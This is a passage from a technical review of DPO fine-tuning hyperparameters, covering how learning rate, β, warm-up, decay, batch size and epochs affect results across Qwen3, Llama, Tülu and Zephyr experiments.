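| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ ↑, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ ↑, β 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ ↑, β 0.01 |
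| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ ↓, β 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ ↓, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ ↑, β 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ ↑, β 0.02 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, β 0.01 |

At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for static tests is ten times the best one for conversation. Seven of the eleven parts of the combined score are static tests, so it doesn't resolve this conflict. Giving the two groups equal weight moved the best rate at 8B from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

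With a different selection of static benchmarks, a different setting could easily have had the best static score. Rankings from any two chat benchmarks were fairly similar, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size, but for static benchmarks the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27. Static benchmarks measure different abilities, so a person tuning on one or two of them is tuning for those abilities and not for general quality.

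The learning rate can create a similar tradeoff outside conversation. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over learning rate and β for a model that modifies molecules. At higher learning rates, the model improved the desired properties more often, but the new molecules resembled the originals less. A larger β weakened both effects. The best setting depends on how much of the original molecule the chemist needs to keep.

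The choice of judge mattered less, except for the smallest model. From 1.7B upwards, the correlation between the two judges' chat rankings was between 0.90 and 0.98. At 0.6B it was −0.27, so the 0.6B chat optimum in the table is not very informative. Perhaps the answers of such a small model differ too little for any judge to rank them.

An average over several chat benchmarks can also hide a conflict between them. For the 8B Llama model, three of the rankings were almost the same, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.95, while AlpacaEval's correlated negatively with each of them. Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is the format, because AlpacaEval's judge gives a one-token verdict without an explanation. Answer length, which they don't discuss, could also be the cause, since only AlpacaEval's score is corrected for it. If some settings scored well because they made the model write more,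 they would lose that advantage on AlpacaEval but keep it on the other three benchmarks.

### Larger models did best with smaller learning rates

The learning rates that gave the best chat scores were 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the two small Qwen3 models and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the three larger ones. The best rate also fell with size for the Llama models, from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 1B to 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 3B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B, though the 8B model is from a different release and two of these three values are at the edge of the grid.

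A plausible reason, which the experiments don't test, is that Adam limits each parameter's step separately, so a model with more parameters can change its outputs more at the same learning rate.

The exact values are less reliable than the direction. At 4B and 8B, the best learning rate was the lowest on the grid, so the true optimum may be lower. The team tried smaller rates only at 14B, where 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ did worse. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) settled on DPO learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gives some reason to look below 4 × 10⁻⁷.

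The trend is also uncertain among the smallest models. Mahadik and colleagues fitted a quadratic surface to each model's chat scores and used it to estimate the best learning rate. The estimated best rate rises from 0.6B to 1.7B and then falls, but the best actual runs show no such rise. A quadratic surface in two variables has six coefficients, and each of the two small models had only ten runs to determine them.

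When the nine core settings were ranked by chat score, the rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B were similar (correlation 0.70), as were those at 4B, 8B and 14B (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that worked well for the small models tended to work poorly for the large ones.

This reversal is largely the same finding as the decline in the best learning rate with model size. Learning rates in the core grid run from 1 to 4 × 10⁻⁶. The best rate is at or above the top of that range for the small models and below the bottom for the large ones, so raising the rate within the grid helps the small models and hurts the large ones. A smooth decline in the best rate with model size would produce this reversal on a grid placed between the two groups. The individual correlations are also not very informative, because with only nine settings a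 rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and most of the negative ones fall short of that.

Some results don't fit a smooth shift with model size. At both 0.6B and 1.7B, the core setting with the best combined score was a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01. This setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, practically the worst of the nine, but only 0.287 at 8B. Yet the best setting at 4B had the same β and half the learning rate.

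At 4B, the drop in performance between learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ seems more likely to be real than the result of one unlucky run. The team trained each setting with a single random seed, but another 4B run at 4 × 10⁻⁶, with β = 0.04, also did badly, with a regret of 0.92.

On the core grid, the 8B and 14B models had the same best setting, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01, yet the published regret at 4B was 0.028 for the 8B model's choice and 0.251 for the 14B model's. These results are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the team standardised the scores over different sets of runs in the two analyses, which can change the top-ranked setting. Small differences in regret shouldn't carry much weight in any case.

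Settings didn't transfer reliably between models of similar size from different families either. The combined rankings of the nine settings had a correlation of 0.67 between Qwen3-0.6B and the 1B Llama, but −0.67 between the 4B Qwen3 and the 3B Llama, and −0.40 between the two 8B models.

### A change of dataset, or of training length?

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine core settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models, and compared the settings that had the best combined scores.

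| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret of the Dolci choice on UltraFeedback | Regret of the UltraFeedback choice on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
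| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, β 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. The authors conclude that settings don't transfer between datasets.

But the runs also differed in length. One epoch took 469 steps on UltraFeedback and 2,031 on Dolci, or 4.3 times as many. Both used the same schedule, in which the learning rate rises to a peak and then falls, so its sum over a run is about half the peak times the number of steps. For the best 14B runs, that sum is about 0.0010 on Dolci and about 0.0009 on UltraFeedback.

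Training length alone could account for the whole change in learning rate. If a model needs a certain total amount of movement regardless of the data, the best UltraFeedback rate should be 4.3 times the best Dolci rate. That is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ at 8B and 14B, and more at the smaller sizes. The grid ends at 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the highest rate should perform best at all five sizes, and it did. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

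It doesn't explain the change in β as easily. β went from 0.01 to 0.04 at four of the five sizes, and the data may well matter for that change. The two sets of runs also truncated long texts differently, at 4,096 tokens for Dolci and 2,048 for UltraFeedback.

The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations, such as training on UltraFeedback for four epochs or on a quarter of the Dolci pairs. The intermediate checkpoints provide only weak evidence. At step 200 of the Dolci runs, the chat rankings for 8B and 14B still matched the final rankings poorly, which is consistent with both a length effect and noise.

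*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a suitable design, combining three learning rates with two training lengths (52 and 104 updates) for two modified versions of DPO. Until someone applies this design to ordinary DPO on both datasets, the safe conclusion is that a learning rate doesn't transfer to a dataset of very different size.

### How much an early checkpoint reveals

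Full runs take a lot of compute, so dropping bad settings early would help. Mahadik and colleagues saved and tested the Dolci models every 200 steps. At step 600, about 30% of the way through, the correlations between the current and final combined rankings were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. For the 4B model, the top-ranked setting at step 600 was also the best at the end, while the best setting from the 1.7B model was almost the worst.

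On UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at step 144, again about 30% of the way through training, had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final rankings. An earlier cutoff would have been risky, because the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 at step 96. For the 3B and 8B Llama models, the settings that led after 20% of training also finished first. For the 1B Llama model, the setting that finished first did not take the lead until step 1,400.

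These correlations probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The early and final checkpoints come from the same run, with the same random seed and data order, so any luck in the run affects both. The correlations show how well an early checkpoint predicts the final one in the same run, but not whether a second run with the same settings would give a similar result.

The early checkpoints also came from runs with a full-length schedule, so at step 600 the learning rate was still about 80% of its peak. Short runs in which the learning rate falls to zero by step 600 may produce a different ranking, for the same reason that the UltraFeedback ranking differed.

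The team also simulated automatic search methods on surfaces fitted to the finished runs. With enough computing time for about 16 full runs, CQR, a method that predicts the results of new settings from completed runs, beat random search on all four kinds of surface by a modest 0.08 to 0.16 on the standardised chat score. With enough for only about two full runs, no method did better than random choice.

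### Two sweeps with flatter results

Other sweeps make DPO look much less sensitive to hyperparameters. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* includes a paraphrase-detection experiment in which a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an accuracy between about 89.6% and 89.75% at all three learning rates (5 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵).

The range was only fourfold, but the task explains more. The model gives a score z to each of two labels, and the loss in the paper has no reference policy. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then just the difference between the scores, and the loss becomes

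$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_c - z_r)\big)$$

At β = 1, this loss is exactly the standard loss for supervised classification. The probabilities of the two labels add up to 1, so the chosen label must become more probable whenever its margin over the rejected label grows. Probability therefore cannot shift to unseen text, as it can when DPO is used for open-ended answers, where that shift makes it risky.

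The model had also already had nine epochs of supervised training on the same labels, so it had little left to learn. The sweep shows that the learning rate and β matter little when fine-tuning a nearly finished classifier, but it provides almost no evidence about DPO for a chatbot.

The second case is closer to normal DPO. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral-8B to distinguish answers supported by a set of retrieved documents from unsupported ones. They trained on 2,540 preference pairs for three epochs and varied one setting at a time around a default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a default β of 0.1.

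| Learning rate | Accuracy | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 70.5% | 0.01 | 70.1% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 73.7% | 0.05 | 71.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.1% | 0.1 | 73.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69.4% | 0.2 | 72.9% |

Before training, the model scored 56.8%, so even the worst learning rate kept three quarters of the gain. In the 4B experiment by Mahadik and colleagues, the worst settings lost the entire gain. The differences in the legal sweep are probably not due to chance alone, since three seeds of a closely related run had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But the test has just 373 pairs, so each accuracy is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. Franzone and colleagues also scored the sweep on the test pairs themselves, which makes the default look slightly better than it is.

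The legal sweep and the 4B grid both cover a factor of 20 in learning rate, so the width of the range can't explain why the results are flatter.

A more promising candidate is that the legal model trained with adapters, the small added matrices of the LoRA technique. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices B and A, which are the only parts that learn:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

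The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Adapters need much higher learning rates than full training. In supervised experiments, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that the best rate was about ten times as high for adapters as for full training. Those experiments didn't cover DPO, but if the same ratio holds there, the legal sweep corresponds to full-training rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, with an optimum at 2 × 10⁻⁶. That range is nearly the same as the 4B grid's, and the optimum matches the rate that gave the grid's best combined score.

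Adapters might also work well over a wider range of learning rates than full training does. Thinking Machines observed this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Adapters probably aren't the main reason for the flat legal results, because they don't make training insensitive to the learning rate in general. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a classification experiment with 15 seeds in which adapters scored 86.3% to 86.9% at moderate learning rates, 83.6% at the planned rate and 68.0% at five times the planned rate. Full training gave flatter results. The best rate for adapters was again ten times the best one for full training.

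The most likely reason is what the studies measured. Franzone and colleagues checked whether the model gives the better of two existing answers a higher probability, without having it generate text. DPO trains this ability directly, and a model can keep it while the text it generates gets worse. Ranking accuracies also varied little in the study of implicit reward models described earlier. The learning rate may matter little for a model that will only rank answers. To show that adapters also make DPO less sensitive to these settings for conversation, someone would have to run the same grid with and without adapters and have a judge compare the generated answers.

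### Choosing settings for a new model

A published setting is most useful as the centre of a small search, and it should ideally come from a run with a similar model size and number of steps. Spacing learning rates by a factor of two is reasonable, since the 4B model's combined score fell substantially between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. For full training of models with 4 billion parameters or more, the range should extend below 4 × 10⁻⁷. If the planned run is much shorter than the published one, the search should also include higher rates. Mahadik and colleagues advise varying β along with the learning rate, and extending the grid whenever the best setting lies at its edge.

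With adapters, ten times the full-training learning rate is a reasonable first guess, though it still needs testing. According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often forget to raise the rate when they switch from full training. For DPO with adapters, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) arrived at 1 × 10⁻⁴, five times the best rate in the legal sweep.

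Under the α/r scaling shown above, the LoRA rank has little effect on the best learning rate, which Thinking Machines saw change by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that under other scalings the best rate can be inversely proportional to the rank. Tuning the rate is more urgent than trying variants of LoRA, because *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that the variants performed about equally well once each had its own best learning rate.

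Comparing settings at an early checkpoint saves compute. Training nine settings to 30% takes as much compute as 2.7 full runs, and finishing the best three adds 2.1, for a total of 4.8 instead of 9. Each run should follow the schedule of a full run from the start, so that the best three can continue from their checkpoints. Repeating the two best settings with a second seed adds two more runs and shows whether the difference between them is real, which cannot be determined from any of the grids by Mahadik and colleagues.

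For a chat model, settings should be compared on several conversation benchmarks, at least one of which corrects for length, plus a few static tests to detect lost abilities. Validation loss can be used to identify a run that has broken down, but not to choose between runs that haven't. If two settings perform about equally, the lower learning rate is the more cautious choice because it usually keeps the model closer to the SFT model.

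## Warm-up, decay, training length and batch size

Mahadik and colleagues varied the peak learning rate and β but not the warm-up, decay, batch size or number of epochs, so their main grids don't show how much those settings matter. Published DPO recipes differ on these settings, with one to three epochs and batches of 12 to 128 pairs, and few of the differences are based on experiments.

### What warm-up and decay do

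At Adam's first step, both running averages contain a single gradient g, so the fraction that multiplies the learning rate is g/|g|, which is 1 or −1. Every parameter moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, and the direction depends on a single batch. Later, the numerator averages about ten batches, and a parameter's step shrinks if its gradients point in different directions across them. If the gradient is pure noise, the fraction settles at a typical size of about 0.23 under the usual settings, so without warm-up the parameter's first step would be about four times as large as its later ones. In a 469-step run with a 10% warm-up, the first step uses about a fiftieth of the peak rate.

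The DPO loss can't restrain these first steps either, because the gradient weights fall only once the policy has moved.

Most tests of warm-up come from kinds of training other than DPO, where it seems to act more as a safeguard than as a way to improve quality. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that in supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, warm-up made little difference to accuracy but made training more robust across batch sizes. The choice of scheduler, such as cosine decay, shifted accuracy by about 5%. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), which pretrained a 100-million-parameter model, the ranking of warm-up lengths before decay mostly stayed the same after it. Where the ranking changed, at higher peak learning rates, longer warm-ups did better.

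Decay has a particular use in DPO because the model may never converge under the loss alone. Late in a run, more of the gradient comes from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, some of which are mislabeled. A falling learning rate limits how much these late batches can change the model. After a 10% warm-up, the last third of a run contributes 35% of the summed learning rate at a constant rate, 12% under linear decay and 7% under cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave down to zero.

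### How far a run can travel

The summed learning rate, which roughly limits how far any one parameter can move, depends on the whole recipe and not only on the peak. Linear and cosine decay to zero both average half the peak, whatever the length of the warm-up, so for either of them

$$\text{summed rate} = \frac{\text{peak} \times \text{steps}}{2} = \frac{\text{peak} \times \text{pairs} \times \text{epochs}}{2 \times \text{batch size}}$$

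If the rate stays constant after a 10% warm-up, the average is 0.95 of the peak.

As an example, two runs train on 60,000 pairs in batches of 32, or 1,875 steps per epoch, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The first run lasts one epoch with linear decay, so its learning rate summed over all steps is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,875 / 2, or about 0.00047. The second lasts three epochs at a constant rate after warm-up, so its sum is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 5,625 × 0.95, or about 0.0027, where the 0.95 accounts for warm-up. The second sum is 5.7 times the first, with a factor of 3 from the extra epochs and 1.9 from the lack of decay.

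Parameters reach this limit only if their gradients always point the same way. If the gradients were pure noise, the steps would largely cancel, and the distance would grow with the square root of the summed squares of the learning rates. The second run would then move the parameters 2.9 times as far as the first. Real runs should fall between these two cases, so two recipes that both report a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ can still differ several-fold in how far they move the model from the reference.

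### Batch size

Increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 pairs, with the same peak learning rate and number of epochs, cuts the number of steps to a quarter, and with it the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Under Adam, the larger batch does not make each update much larger.

With a batch four times as large, training on the same data takes a quarter as many steps. How much to raise the learning rate to compensate depends on the noise in the gradient. If the gradient is nearly the same in every batch, the rate has to rise fourfold to cover the same distance. If noise dominates, doubling the rate is enough, because averaging four times as many pairs halves the noise and so doubles the consistent part of Adam's fraction.

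Misreporting the batch size can therefore harm a replication as much as misreporting the learning rate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a "global batch size of 4" with 8 accumulation steps on four GPUs. That setup needs at least 32 pairs per update, so 4 is probably the batch size per GPU. Anyone who used a global batch size of 4 would train for at least eight times as many steps as the original run.

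### From three epochs to one

Early DPO settings followed those of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Hugging Face released in 2023. Its DPO stage ran for three epochs on UltraFeedback, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a 10% warm-up, linear decay, a batch size of 32 and β = 0.1. The Allen Institute for AI adopted these settings later that year for its Tülu 2 models, including the 70-billion-parameter model.

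The institute later tested them in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). It trained an early 8B SFT model on UltraFeedback and averaged the scores over a set of benchmarks. The SFT model scored 55.7, and ordinary DPO with the older settings lowered that to 55.2. The other DPO runs all used length normalisation and batches of 32. The summed rates in this table are calculated for about 60,000 pairs, with the learning rate decaying to zero.

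| Peak rate | Epochs | β | Summed rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 2 | 0.0014 | 46.8 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 5 | 0.0014 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 10 | 0.0014 | 55.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 15 | 0.0014 | 55.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 5 | 0.0003 | 56.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 5 | 0.0005 | 57.3 |

Cutting training from three epochs to one at β = 5 raised the score by 3.9 points. Keeping three epochs and dividing the learning rate by five raised it by 2.7. Both changes reduce the learning rate summed over training, so the simplest explanation is that the original run moved the model too far. The β column also supports this, since a larger β shrinks the gradient weights sooner and the score returns to exactly that of the SFT model.

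The table has no one-epoch run of ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show whether ordinary DPO would have gained as much from a shorter run.

The final 8B recipe kept the peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the single epoch but raised the batch size to 128. It also used 271,409 pairs, about 4.5 times as many as UltraFeedback. The two changes nearly cancel, so training took about 2,100 steps instead of 1,900.

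For the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues lowered the learning rate and raised the batch size because this is common in SFT with larger models. They also tested the learning rate on two mixtures of preference data.

| Peak rate | Score on first mixture | Score on final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.12 | not run |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.06 | not run |

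They chose 2 × 10⁻⁷ and concluded that the best rate depends on the mixture. It may depend mainly on the mixture's size. The final mixture had 334,302 pairs, and the first probably had about 90,000, judging by the sizes of its parts. If so, with batches of 128, the summed rate was about 0.0002 to 0.0003 in the better run on each mixture, and more than twice that in the run at 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the final mixture. Six runs are too few to confirm this, but in the Qwen3 grids a lower peak also worked better on the larger dataset.

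### Later recipes, copied and tested

Alrashed (2024) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolTulu, and argued that small models need a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size. One DPO run used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ with batches of 12, and the other used 5 × 10⁻⁷ with batches of 32. The first run's ratio is 17 times that of the 8B Tülu 3 model. Because both models trained on the same preference data for one epoch, the first run's learning rate summed over all steps is also 17 times as high.

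The high-ratio model scored higher than the lower-ratio model on IFEval (67.7% against 56.6%) and GSM8K (51.6% against 44.7%), but lower on ARC (51.5% against 57.1%). However, the two runs started from different SFT models, which already differed in the same directions. The SFT models scored 61.0% and 47.8% on IFEval, so the DPO stage narrowed the gap from 13.2 points to 11.1. On GSM8K it widened the gap by only 0.7 points. Alrashed's systematic grid over learning rate and batch size covered SFT of a 135-million-parameter model, not DPO, so the evidence for a high ratio in DPO itself is weak.

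Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports more tests, made for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or after extended reasoning. Its loss was APO-zero, a close relative of DPO. The team tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, against 2 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. In the reasoning mode, scores fell once the rate exceeded a tenth of the SFT rate. In the direct mode the best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, mostly because of one coding benchmark, and the team settled on 10⁻⁶. Among values of β from 0.01 to 0.99, 0.1 did best, and lower ones left the model worse than before. (The playbook explains that a lower β keeps the model closer to the reference, which is the reverse of the theory.)

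Based on these runs and experience with Zephyr, Hugging Face recommends searching for a DPO learning rate between a fifth and a twentieth of the SFT rate. Both Tülu 3 models used exactly a tenth, which is within this range. The best rate for chat in the larger Qwen3 models was a seventy-fifth of the SFT rate, well below the range. The SFT rate depends on the batch size and data used for SFT, so there is no reason to expect a fixed ratio.

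The next table lists the complete recipes. The β of 5 applies to per-token averages and, for 300-token answers, corresponds to about 0.017 on DPO's usual scale. The summed rates are again calculated from the settings, using about 60,000 pairs for Zephyr and Tülu 2.

| Model | Size | Peak rate | Schedule | Batch | Epochs | β | Summed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (2023) | 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 32 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
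| Tülu 2 (2023) | 7B to 70B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 32 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0014 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 128 | 1 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 128 | 1 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| SmolTulu, high ratio (2024) | 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 12 | 1 | 5 | 0.0090 |
| SmolTulu, low ratio (2024) | 1.7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 32 | 1 | 5 | 0.0021 |
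| Qwen3, best for chat (2026) | 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up, linear | 128 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The schedule column hardly varies because teams reused earlier schedules. Tülu 2 took its schedule from Zephyr, and SmolTulu took its from Tülu 3. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) adopts what it calls the standard pipeline, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a 10% warm-up, cosine decay, batches of 32 and two epochs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports sweeps of learning rate and β near the defaults of earlier work, always with cosine decay, a 3% warm-up and one epoch. Lambert and colleagues compared training with and without warm-up for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, but their published DPO comparisons don't vary warm-up.

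*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later Allen Institute model family, also cites Tülu 3 to support training for only one epoch. The published evidence for that choice is the single pair of runs that scored 53.4 and 57.3.

The Olmo 3 team tested training length in another way, by tuning the number of preference pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, beyond which more data either didn't help or lowered scores. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still rising when the other two began to fall. The team therefore swept the learning rate and dataset size together "to control the amount of total optimization". It also read sample answers before choosing a checkpoint, because changes in tone or length may not show up in benchmark scores.

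### Learning rate and duration on HelpSteer2

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports the most direct test of training length. The runs used a 1B Llama model, HelpSteer2 (a human preference dataset) and batches of 128. Each of three learning rates was tested for 52 and 104 updates, or one and two epochs. The rate stayed constant after a warm-up of 20 updates. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 224 prompts with those of an ordinary DPO model. AO and WR are the paper's two modified DPO losses, which add a required margin and a learned scale for each prompt.

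| Learning rate | AO, 52 updates | AO, 104 updates | WR, 52 updates | WR, 104 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 54.7% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 60.3% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 53.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.4% | 54.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

These win rates show no effect of training length. Averaged over both losses and all learning rates, the win rate is 55.1% after one epoch and 56.2% after two. Each result is uncertain by about ±6.5 points, and each setting ran with only one seed. Under WR, the second epoch raised the win rate at the lowest and highest learning rates and lowered it at the middle one, which looks like noise.

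The sweep's settings are also mild, with summed learning rates from about 0.00004 to 0.0005. The highest is about the level of the 8B Tülu 3 recipe. The results suggest that a second epoch is harmless on a small dataset with large batches. The sweep doesn't test Zephyr's 0.0014 or higher values, and it doesn't compare constant rates with decaying ones.

### Whether later epochs do harm

The Zephyr model clearly overfit. After one epoch it ranked almost every training pair correctly, yet its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval didn't suffer, and the best model came from three epochs. This suggests that a model can memorise the pairs and still improve as a chatbot. However, those 2023 scores weren't corrected for answer length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain.

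Lambert and colleagues found the opposite with the same number of epochs, peak rate and batch size, but they used length normalisation and an average score that mostly covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that when Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters were trained with DPO, the checkpoint after the first epoch generally had the lowest validation loss. This is weak evidence against long runs, because validation loss is a poor guide to the quality of answers and the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times that of the 70B Tülu 3 model. In one 70B run at β = 0.05, the model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the team had to raise β to 0.2.

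Much of this disagreement may arise because "overfitting" covers two processes. A model can memorise pairs that it sees repeatedly, or it can drift too far from the reference, and extra epochs encourage both. The Olmo 3 results separate them to some extent. Those runs lasted one epoch, so repetition can't have caused the decline in some scores as the number of pairs grew. The decline was milder for SmolLM3, whose scores were stable between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, except in the reasoning mode, where they dropped beyond 100,000.

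Repeating prompts may itself hurt performance. Lambert and colleagues enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming new pairs from the existing answers to each prompt. The average score stayed about the same, with slight losses on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading-comprehension test. When they added pairs with new prompts instead, several scores rose noticeably. Extra steps can therefore help when the prompts are new, although the two experiments used different data.

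A cleaner test would train two models for the same number of steps with the same schedule, one on 180,000 distinct pairs and the other on 60,000 pairs seen three times. No one has run this test yet, and so far the total distance the model moves during training explains more of the published results than the number of epochs does. For example, three epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ left the early Tülu 3 model slightly better than its SFT starting point, while three epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁷ left it clearly worse.

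## What the reference policy does during training

The reference policy affects the DPO loss only through one number per preference pair, the reference margin. If each training pair has the same margin under two reference models, training with either model gives the same run, even if the two would write completely different answers. In an ordinary run, the reference is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the reference margin equals the policy margin at the start of training.

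This number is part of the distribution from which the theory derives the ideal policy. It also sets the zero point of the implicit reward and affects how much weight each pair receives.

### The three roles

In the theory, the ideal policy is the reference reweighted by reward. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out what this means for a single pair. If a share p of people prefer the chosen answer and their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

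$$\text{ideal policy margin} = \text{reference margin} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the added term is the 14 nats calculated earlier. A pair with a reference margin of −4 ends at +10, but a pair with a reference margin of −30 ends at −16, so even a perfectly trained policy gives the rejected answer in that pair the higher probability. At β = 0.01, the added term is 139 nats, and the second pair ends at +109.

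The reference policy sets the baseline for the implicit reward, which is zero when the policy and the reference give an answer the same probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and a long answer has a log-probability of −240 under the policy and −250 under the reference, while a short one has −42 and −40. The implicit reward is +1 for the long answer and −0.2 for the short one, although the short answer is far more probable under the policy. Much of the effect of length cancels out because a long answer is improbable under both models.

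The weighting role follows from the gradient weight, which in terms of the two margins is

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\text{reference margin} - \text{policy margin})\big)$$

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen et al., 2025) describes the reference as a "data weight adjuster" for this reason. The table shows the weight for four combinations of margins. The last column gives the weight with the reference removed from the loss.

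| Policy margin | Reference margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.1, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | +10 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| −5 | −5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| +10 | +10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| +10 | −5 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The two middle rows show the equal weights at the start of an ordinary run. The outer rows can occur at the first step only if the reference and the policy are different models. A pair then gets a high weight if the reference ranks it better than the policy does, and a low weight in the opposite case. Pan and colleagues consider the uniform start wasteful, since research on other learning tasks has found that unequal weights can help. At β = 0.01 the same margins give the pairs nearly equal weights, so a different reference has to differ from the policy by far more than 15 nats to have much effect early on.

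### A sweep over β on two 7B models

β multiplies both the policy margin and the reference margin, so it controls how strongly the reference influences training. Liu and colleagues varied β on two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, the Mistral model that became Zephyr and the Llama 2 model that became Tülu 2. They otherwise followed Zephyr's recipe, but kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

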